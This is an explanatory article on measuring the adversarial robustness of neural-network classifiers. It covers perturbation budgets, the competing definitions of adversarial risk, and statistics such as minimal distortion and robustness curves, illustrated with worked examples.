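# Attack-based measures of adversarial robustness in neural networks and their relation to formal risk

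## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and risk

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. A changed input that makes the model err is called an adversarial example. The subject predates today's neural networks. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spammers could get past simple spam filters by adding innocent words to their emails. It grew into a large research field after neural networks became the standard method for image recognition in the 2010s, and most measurements of robustness still use images.

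Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking the model. They run an algorithm that searches for a harmful small change to each test image, then report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. Statisticians and learning theorists define a different quantity, adversarial risk, which depends on the worst small change that exists, whether or not any algorithm finds it. The error rate under an attack can therefore be much lower than the adversarial risk.

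### Classifiers, scores and loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. For an image, the input x is a list of pixel values, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). A neural network computes a real number for each class, called a score or logit, and returns the class with the highest score. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write the network as a function f that maps d pixel values to C scores, one per class.

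Logits can take any real value. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" become probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

A loss is a number that is larger for worse answers. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average over many images is the error rate. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example it is 0.35 if the picture shows a cat, 1.35 if it shows a dog and 3.35 if it shows a ship. Robustness figures nearly always use the zero-one loss, but it is little help in finding a harmful change to an image, because it stays at 0 until the label changes and so doesn't show which changes bring the network closer to an error. Cross-entropy is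 more helpful because it rises smoothly as the probability of the correct class falls.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the gradient for a three-pixel image is (3, −1, 0.5), then brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.01. An attacker changes the image while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights while the data stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks, also computes the input gradient efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

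Three public collections of labelled images recur throughout the research:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits, in greyscale, at 28 × 28 pixels. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives its usual size as 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and describes it as too easy for current research: many networks get below 0.5% error.
- CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and ships, with 10,000 test images.
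- ImageNet, as practitioners use the word, means the classification data of a 2012 competition: photographs from the web in 1,000 classes, 118 of them breeds of dog.

The best ordinary models reach 99.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on unaltered ImageNet images, according to figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models.

### The size of a change

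The two most common measures of the size of a change to an image are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Suppose a three-pixel image with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) is changed to (0.53, 0.16, 0.90). The perturbation is the difference between the two, (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04² + 0², which is 0.05. Its ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single value, which is 0.04. An attacker who has changed one pixel by 0.04 can change all the others by up to 0.04 without increasing the ℓ∞ norm, but each additional pixel changed increases the ℓ2 norm.

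The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. Together with the norm, it defines an image's perturbation set, which is all the altered versions the attacker may use. Pixel values must also stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The denominator is 255 because a typical digital image uses 8 bits for each value, which gives 256 levels, from 0 to 255. The smallest possible step is therefore 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than this step, because the camera or file format discards them. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel up or down by as much as eight levels, about 3% of the range. Researchers write this budget as 8/255, as 0.031, or as 8 when the pixel scale runs to 255, so readers need to convert figures before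 comparing them.

Croce and colleagues set the perturbation budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under ℓ∞, and at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still uses all three. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving every one by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the image can shift each value by only 2.3 levels. Using the whole budget on one value would shift it by 127 levels, but the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8.

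A budget also does not carry over from one dataset to another. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, about eight times 8/255, reasoning that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. Croce and colleagues describe the convention behind all these values, which is to choose ε small enough that no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

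### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that for every network and image they tried, they could compute a nearly indistinguishable image that the network misclassified. They named these images adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such faint changes to the number of pixels in an image. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts each value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε·m·n. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so for the same ε and m, its score moves 1,024 times as far as that of an image with three values. Deep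 networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the effect to persist.

Ordinary training still does not remove the weakness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports test accuracies of 95.8% and 95.0% for two undefended face-recognition networks. A standard group of attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 reduced the accuracy of both to zero on a sample of 1,024 validation images. Networks trained specifically for robustness do much better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255.

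An attacker's knowledge of a system limits what they can compute. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can calculate gradients exactly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a deployed product, but most robustness evaluations assume white-box access because their purpose is to test the model against the worst adversary, and because the evaluator normally has the model.

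### Expected and empirical risk

A loss describes the answer to one input. To describe a whole model, one averages the loss over the distribution D that produces the inputs and their labels. That average is the expected risk, the starting point for Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*:

R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn at random from D.

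With the zero-one loss, R(f) is the probability that the model gets a new input wrong. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has the full distribution of photographs that a model might meet. What people have is a test set of n labelled examples, and they compute the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ].

Two standard CIFAR-10 networks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) classify 9,497 and 9,478 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so their empirical risks under the zero-one loss are 5.03% and 5.22%.

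The empirical risk on a fresh test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk. Each test example is a random draw from D, so its loss has expected value R(f), and so does the average of n such losses. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) state in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that this holds for a test set of any size. A particular test set may contain too many hard images or too many easy ones, but the estimate has no tendency to err in either direction. For a bounded loss, the typical gap between empirical and expected risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the test set grows.

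The test examples must be fresh because the argument treats f as fixed before anyone draws them. If a developer tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest test error, the choice of f depends on the test set, and that error will tend to underestimate the risk. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, far from the textbook ideal of fresh data.

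The estimate also concerns only one trained network. Eve and colleagues distinguish the risk of a trained predictor from the risk of the learning algorithm that produced it. With different training data or a different random start, the same algorithm would produce a somewhat different network. A test error of 5.03% is therefore stronger evidence about the tested network than about the training method.

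### A worst case inside the average

Expected risk averages the loss at each input x, while adversarial risk averages the largest loss in the perturbation set of x. We can still estimate the average over inputs from random test images, but there is no similarly simple way to find the maximum loss for each input.

Trying perturbations at random does not work, because too few of them produce adversarial examples. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. Random noise about five times as strong, with a standard deviation of 0.3, caused errors on 5% of them.

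Checking every perturbation is also infeasible. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² altered images, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy under norm budgets is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known exact method is efficient in every case, even if it avoids checking each image individually.

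So the evaluator has to search, guided by the gradient or some other clue, and the search can fail. It may stop at a perturbation that raises the loss when another would raise it more, or find no adversarial example for an image that has many. It never overestimates the worst-case loss, because every loss it finds comes from a perturbation in the allowed set, so the errors do not cancel when averaged over images. Uesato and colleagues point out that the test loss is an unbiased estimate of expected risk, whereas the average loss that a particular attack achieves is a downward-biased estimate of adversarial risk.

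Suppose a network classifies every unaltered image correctly, adversarial examples exist within the budget for 60% of images, and an attack finds them for only 40% of images. The evaluator will report that about 60% of images are robust, when only 40% are. Using 10,000 test images instead of 1,000 makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 40%.

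## Defining the risk that is to be measured

An attack estimates adversarial risk and may underestimate it. A definition of this risk must specify which inputs the attacker may search for the worst case, and which answer counts as an error once the input has changed. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that there is no universally agreed definition. Some variants differ only in mathematical detail, such as whether the attacker alters single inputs or the whole distribution. The choice of what counts as an error matters much more, and can change the risk of the same classifier, on the same inputs and at the same budget, from almost zero to 100%.

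### Average, local and worst-case risk

Uesato and colleagues set two stricter quantities beside the expected risk R(f), the average loss over the distribution D:

- Worst-case risk: W(f) = max loss(f(x), y), taken over every pair (x, y) that D can produce.
- Adversarial risk: L(f) = E[ max loss(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ within distance ε of x, and the average runs over D.

(Strictly, each maximum is a supremum, because a loss can come arbitrarily close to a value without reaching it.)

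Worst-case risk seems suited to cases where a single failure would be a catastrophe, since a low expected risk does not rule one out, but it has two practical defects. With the zero-one loss, it equals 1 if the classifier gets any possible input wrong, so a network that errs on 5% of images has the same score as one that errs on one in a billion. It is also even harder to compute than the maximum for a single image, because the search covers the whole input space. This search requires knowing which images D can produce and the right label for each, and that mapping from images to labels is what the network was supposed to learn.

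Adversarial risk is still an average over inputs, but it uses the highest loss within a neighbourhood of size ε around each input. The attacker starts from an image whose label is known. By convention, ε is meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged, so the same label applies to every x′ in the neighbourhood, and an ordinary optimisation algorithm can search for the highest loss.

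The three risks satisfy R(f) ≤ L(f) ≤ W(f). Adversarial risk is at least the expected risk because x belongs to its own neighbourhood, so the maximum there is no smaller than the loss at x. It is at most the worst-case risk because an average of local maxima cannot exceed the global maximum, provided that the neighbourhoods contain only inputs that D can produce, as Uesato and colleagues require. Attacks on image classifiers usually search every image within ε, including images that no camera would record. A network could then be right on every natural image but wrong on some unnatural image within ε of each, which would give it a worst-case risk of 0 over natural images and an adversarial risk of 1.

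Uesato and colleagues use the term "surrogate adversarial risk" for the average loss that one attack achieves. Even a low L(f) gives assurance only near typical inputs.

### Which answer counts as an error

Suppose an attacker alters a picture x of a handwritten 3 into a nearby picture x′, and write c(x) for the true label of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction f(x′) with:

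- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier gives a different answer from the one it gave before.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original picture.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the true label of the altered picture.

Under each definition, the adversarial risk is the probability that a random input x has at least one such x′ within the budget. The same ideas have other names in learning theory. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball". Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call one minus the corrupted-instance risk "astuteness"; most experimenters call it robust accuracy.

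*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad et al., 2018) proposed a stricter definition that takes true labels from a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if the model classifies the original input correctly, the true label stays the same, and the model misclassifies the perturbed input. The table applies all four definitions to a picture of a 3.

| True label, before → after | Prediction, before → after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Strict |
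|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 3 | 3 → 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 → 3 | 5 → 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | no | no | yes | no |

The top row is the standard adversarial example, which every definition counts. In the next row, the classifier was wrong from the start and the attacker achieved nothing, yet the picture still adds to the corrupted-instance and error-region risks. With a budget of zero, both of these risks equal the ordinary error rate, whereas the prediction-change risk is zero. In the two bottom rows, the attacker has turned the 3 into a real 5. The corrupted-instance definition counts an error if the classifier now answers 5, while the error-region definition counts one if it still answers 3.

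Suggala and colleagues subtract the ordinary error in their formula. For the zero-one loss, their adversarial risk is

E[ max ( 1{f(x′) ≠ c(x)} − 1{f(x) ≠ c(x)} ) ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over the x′ within ε that have the same true label as x. An input that the model already gets wrong contributes nothing. If true labels never change within the budget, the corrupted-instance risk is the sum of the ordinary error and this stricter risk. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, the error rate under attack is 24.72%, of which 6.4 points are ordinary mistakes and the attack adds 18.3.

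Later work still requires that a perturbation preserve the true label, but it does not always subtract the mistakes a model makes on unperturbed inputs. For example, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) excludes perturbations that change the true label but counts an existing mistake as adversarial, with a perturbation of size zero.

### When the definitions agree

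According to Diochnos and colleagues, the three main definitions coincide if two conditions hold. The classifier must be right about the original input, so that f(x) = c(x), and every input x′ in the perturbation set must have the same true label as the original, so that c(x′) = c(x). They call the second condition truth proximity.

The risks stay close when a condition fails for only a few inputs. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can differ only on inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Their risks therefore differ by no more than the ordinary error rate, which is about five percentage points for a standard CIFAR-10 network. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions can differ only on inputs whose perturbation set contains a change of true label, so their risks differ by no more than the share of such inputs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality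 in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes the three definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

Neither condition is guaranteed to hold, and two small problems show how much the numbers can differ. Both problems can be solved exactly, so weaknesses in an attack cannot affect the comparison.

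### A Gaussian example in 100 coordinates

Suppose each input has 100 coordinates and belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each coordinate is 0.3 in class +1 or −0.3 in class −1, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The classifier outputs the sign of the sum of the coordinates.

For an input from class +1, the sum has mean 100 × 0.3 = 30 and standard deviation √100 = 10. The classifier errs when the sum falls below zero, which is three standard deviations below the mean. The ordinary error is therefore Φ(−3), about 0.13%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. By symmetry, the error is the same for class −1.

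An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 does best against an input from class +1 by lowering every coordinate by 0.2, which lowers the sum by 20. The classifier then errs whenever the original sum was below 20, which is one standard deviation below the mean, so the corrupted-instance risk is Φ(−1), about 15.9%. No allowed perturbation lowers the sum further, so this is the exact adversarial risk rather than an estimate from one attack. Moving each coordinate up or down by 0.2 independently at random, with equal probability, raises the error only from 0.13% to about 0.16%. The worst-case risk is 1, because Gaussian noise can in principle produce any input from either class.

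In this calculation, the correct label was the class that generated the input. Suppose instead that the true label is defined as the sign of the sum. The classifier is then correct on every input, altered or not, so its error-region risk is zero. Its corrupted-instance risk is still 15.9%. For example, if the attacker lowers an input's sum from 12 to −8, the classifier predicts −1, which is correct for the new input but counts as an error because the original label was +1. The prediction-change risk is also 15.9%. The risk defined by Suggala and colleagues is zero, because every perturbation that changes the prediction also changes the true label. They analyse Gaussian mixtures of this kind, with the sign of a linear score as the reference classifier.

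The appropriate definition of risk depends on what the label refers to. If the label records a fact about the input's source, such as whether a scanned tumour was malignant, altering the input does not change the correct label, so the corrupted-instance risk is appropriate. If the label describes the input itself, such as whether a column of figures has a positive total, altering the input can change the correct label.

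Error-region risk can also be the larger of the two. Suppose the true label is still the sign of the full sum, but a second classifier adds up only the first 50 coordinates. Its ordinary error is about 1.7%. An attacker can lower the first 50 coordinates by 0.2 each and raise the other 50 by the same amount. The full sum and the true label stay the same, but the partial sum falls by 10, which is enough to fool the classifier on about 24% of inputs. This 24% is its corrupted-instance risk. On a further 5% of inputs, the attacker can lower all 100 coordinates so that the full sum turns negative while the partial sum stays positive. The true label then changes but the classifier's output does not. These inputs count only under the error-region definition, which gives a risk of about 29%. Gourdeau and colleagues note that, in general, neither risk bounds the other.

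### Conjunctions: robust by one definition, fragile by another

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a standard problem in learning theory. Inputs are strings of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the attacker's budget is the number of bits they may flip. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs "true" when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 2 bits, and a learning algorithm produces a hypothesis that lists those 2 and 18 others.

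The hypothesis almost never outputs "true", because that requires 20 random bits all to be 1. To change its output, an attacker usually has to turn every 0 among those bits into a 1, and on average there are 10 zeros. The average distance to a prediction change is exactly half the length of the hypothesis plus a negligible term, here 10 + 2⁻²⁰.

Reaching the error region is far easier. The attacker needs an input on which the true rule outputs "true" and the hypothesis outputs "false". Setting the two essential bits to 1 takes at most two flips. If the other 18 bits are already all 1, the hypothesis also outputs "true", and the attacker must flip one of them to 0. Three flips therefore always suffice, which matches the general upper bound in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* of one plus the length of the shorter rule. The average is almost exactly one flip.

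| Definition | Average number of bits to flip | Risk when the attacker may flip 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 10.0 | 0.13% |
| Corrupted instance | 7.75 | 25.0% |
| Error region | 1.0 | 100% |

Under the strict definition, the risk at three bits is about one in a million, because only inputs with all 20 bits equal to 1 qualify.

This hypothesis errs on 25% of inputs before any attack, since the true rule answers "true" a quarter of the time, but the disagreement persists for hypotheses that are almost always right. Diochnos and colleagues found such hypotheses, which met the condition on the original inputs but not truth proximity, by running a textbook learning algorithm on strings of 100 bits. The algorithm begins with the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops any bit that is 0 in an example labelled "true". When the true rule had 20 bits or more, the 7,232 random training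 examples almost never included one labelled "true", so the algorithm kept all 100 bits. The resulting hypotheses had an average error below 0.01%. The average distance to a prediction change or a corrupted instance was about 50 flips, but the average distance to the error region was about half the length of the true rule, or 10 flips for a rule of 20 bits.

In both versions, the hypothesis looks robust because it gives nearly the same answer everywhere. In the extreme case, a constant classifier has zero prediction-change risk at every budget, however often it is wrong. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) makes the same criticism of measures based on prediction change.

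### Whether small changes keep an image's true label

For images, the appropriate definition of risk depends on whether a person would still give the altered picture its old label. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. For MNIST it was 0.737, against a budget of 0.1. When the distance is more than twice the budget, the perturbation sets of two images from different classes cannot overlap, so no altered image inherits two conflicting labels. The classes in all four collections were this far apart, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images. Pydi and Jog also give separation by twice the budget as the requirement for a corrupted-instance risk of zero.

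But distances between existing images do not show how people would label the images between them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change the true labels of 100 MNIST digits by altering the images within a fixed budget. They counted a success when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, an automated procedure succeeded on 21% of the digits, even though perturbation sets from different classes do not overlap at that budget by Yang and colleagues' measurements. At ε = 0.4, the procedure succeeded on 37%, and altering the digits by hand raised this to 88%.

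One network in that study was mathematically proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly, by the original label, under every perturbation up to 0.4. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by the automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it concerned the corrupted-instance risk, and keeping that risk low at this budget requires the network to keep labelling a digit as a 3 after it has become a 5.

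MNIST budgets are unusually large, and the evidence for CIFAR-10 is less dramatic. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif and colleagues suggesting that true labels can change at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. In 2018 they considered the matter open for smaller budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) partly answered the question by training a CIFAR-10 network to 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and showing people the altered images that the network still got wrong. People failed to classify many of these images too. Some of the errors in the corrupted-instance count therefore come from images whose original label is no longer valid. These errors hardly affect the assessment of an undefended network that fails on every image, but they can affect a comparison between two of the most robust networks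 when their scores differ by a point or two.

### Why experiments use the corrupted-instance definition

Corrupted-instance risk is a more practical choice than error-region risk. To measure error-region risk, an evaluator needs the true label of every altered image that the attack considers. An attack that takes 100 steps on each of 10,000 test images produces a million altered images, and a person would have to label each one. Wang and colleagues call the error-region definition typically not measurable for this reason, and Liu (2026) concludes the same in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. Corrupted-instance risk requires only the network and the label already attached to each test image. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that it also makes sense when labels are noisy and no exact true rule exists. Prediction-change risk requires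 no labels, but it gives a perfect score to a classifier that predicts the same label for every image.

Several theorists nevertheless prefer the error-region definition. They argue that a sensible measure should give the true rule a risk of zero, which corrupted-instance risk does not. An extreme example is the parity rule, which determines whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so if the attacker may flip a single bit, the rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 even when measured against itself. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the attacker's budget covers the whole input space, a constant function minimizes corrupted-instance risk, whereas the true rule minimizes error-region risk.

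Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, add that a corrupted-instance example need not be a misclassified input, although they accept that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. Diochnos and colleagues would keep the definition of risk separate from the method of estimating it. They treat error-region risk as the quantity of interest and the other two definitions as approximations for evaluators who lack the true labels. This is a reasonable way to read a robust accuracy figure if the perturbation budget is small enough for the approximation to hold.

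Liu warns that papers often confuse these definitions and so make claims that only seem to contradict each other. One example is the argument over whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suggala and colleagues proved that, under their strict definition, any classifier that minimises the sum of ordinary and adversarial risk also has the lowest achievable ordinary error, so the two goals do not conflict. Under the corrupted-instance definition, this holds only if the best possible answer never changes within distance ε of an input.

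Suggala and colleagues illustrated the point with inputs spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis. Labels are +1 with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and −1 with probability 0.7 in the left-hand square, so no classifier can have an error below 30%. The natural boundary, halfway between the squares, is one unit from each. They trained linear classifiers to minimise ordinary and corrupted-instance risk together. The ordinary error stayed at 30% for every attack budget up to 1. For larger budgets, it rose when robustness was given enough weight, because the attacker could move inputs across the boundary and the training objective penalised the classifier for answering correctly on the other side.

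## Choosing the statistic: distance, robust accuracy or average failure

Once evaluators have decided what counts as an error, they must combine the results for many perturbations of many images into one number. For each image, they can take the worst loss over its perturbations, the average loss or a quantile, such as the loss that only 1% of perturbations exceed. Across images, they can take a mean, report the share that pass some test, or look only at the few most vulnerable.

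Suppose one in 10,000 of the perturbations allowed for an image causes an error. Under the zero-one loss, the worst loss is 1, the average is 0.0001, and the 99th percentile is 0. The worst loss matters if an attacker is searching for the error, and the average matters if the only threat is random noise from a camera sensor.

Adversarial risk is the mean over images of the worst loss for each image. With the zero-one loss, this mean is the share of images that the network misclassifies in the worst case, and robust accuracy is the remaining share. Several early studies instead measured how much each image had to be perturbed to change the network's answer.

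### Averages of the minimal distortion

The minimal distortion of an image is its distance to the nearest adversarial example. Attacks can only overestimate it, because any adversarial example they find is at least as far away as the nearest one. Szegedy and colleagues measured the distance between an image x and its altered version x′ as

√( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n ),

where n is the number of pixels, 784 for MNIST. This is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by 28, so a distortion of 0.058 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6. They averaged it over the MNIST training images for six models:

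| Model | Test error | Average minimal distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear model trained with the heaviest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has the largest average distortion, but it misclassifies a fifth of unaltered test images. An average distortion does not count such errors against a model unless the evaluator assigns misclassified images a distortion of zero.

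Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divided each distance by the norm of the image itself:

ρ_adv = E[ Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂ ],

where Δ(x) is the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label. Dividing by the norm makes images with different numbers of pixels easier to compare, but the result then depends on brightness. The same perturbation counts for twice as much on an image with half the norm.

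On ImageNet, the perturbations that changed the label had an average norm of 0.0019 times the image's norm for GoogLeNet and 0.0027 times for CaffeNet. CaffeNet again seemed more robust despite being less accurate, with a test error of 42.6% against GoogLeNet's 31.3%. The same happened with the two CIFAR-10 networks, but not with the two MNIST networks.

The choice of attack can reverse such a ranking. With a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained 0.047 for GoogLeNet and 0.035 for CaffeNet. These figures are 13 to 25 times larger, and GoogLeNet looks more robust than CaffeNet. Part of the increase comes from a change of statistic. For the simpler attack, they used the smallest budget that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, which is closer to a 90th percentile than to a mean.

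Distances carry information that robust accuracy at one budget discards. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compare a classifier that withstands perturbations just short of the budget on every image with one that has no robustness. Both have a robust accuracy of 0% at that budget, but their mean distances differ. A mean distance can also hide differences, because a few very robust images can offset many fragile ones.

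### Frequency, severity and the robustness curve

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, used two statistics together. They write ρ(f, x) for the minimal ℓ∞ distance at which the network f changes its answer on x, and define:

- Adversarial frequency: φ(f, ε) = P[ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ], the share of inputs that an attacker with budget ε can change.
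- Adversarial severity: μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ], the average distance among those inputs alone. A smaller value is worse.

The budget was 20 brightness levels out of 255. A CIFAR-10 network with 91.3% accuracy had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.8 levels, so an attacker could change most of its answers, typically with a very small perturbation. LeNet, a small MNIST network, had a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4 levels. After two rounds of further training on adversarial examples, its frequency improved to 5.03%, but its severity worsened slightly to 11.7 levels (lower is worse).

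Severity can worsen even if no image becomes easier to attack. Suppose five images fail at distances of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 levels, so severity is 12. If training pushes the last two beyond the budget, severity becomes 8, the average of the remaining three. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. The definition of severity also varies between papers. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses the term for the mean distance over all inputs, which does not depend on ε.

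Frequency at a single budget is one number. As a function of ε, it is the cumulative distribution of the minimal distortion, because it gives the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting such a curve in place of a figure for one budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, define it with the true label y:

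R(ε) = P[ some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y ].

R(ε) is the corrupted-instance adversarial risk as a function of the budget ε. It equals the ordinary error at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows, because a larger perturbation set contains every smaller one. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is 1 − R(8/255), so it depends on a single point of the curve.

The curve of robust accuracy against the budget ε also determines the distance statistics, if misclassified images count as distance zero. The median distortion is the budget at which half of the images fail. The mean distortion is the area under the curve, because an image at distance d counts toward robust accuracy at every budget below d and at none above it.

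### Rankings that change with the budget

Suppose two networks each classify ten test images, with these minimal distances in levels out of 255:

- Network A: 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9.
- Network B: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 10, 12, 13, 15.

Each network misclassifies one unaltered image, and each has a mean distance of exactly 6. Their robust accuracies are:

| Budget (levels of 255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
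|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Network B | 90% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

Network A has much higher robust accuracy than the other network at 4/255 and much lower at 8/255, and both budgets are common in published work. The two robust accuracy curves must cross because they differ but the networks have the same mean distance. If one network were at least as good at every budget and better over some range, the area under its curve would be larger, and so would its mean distance.

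Risse and colleagues proved that such reversals can be as frequent as one likes. For any two lists of budgets with none in common, they constructed a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. They also found reversals among real CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the share of test images that each network got wrong under attack:

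| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

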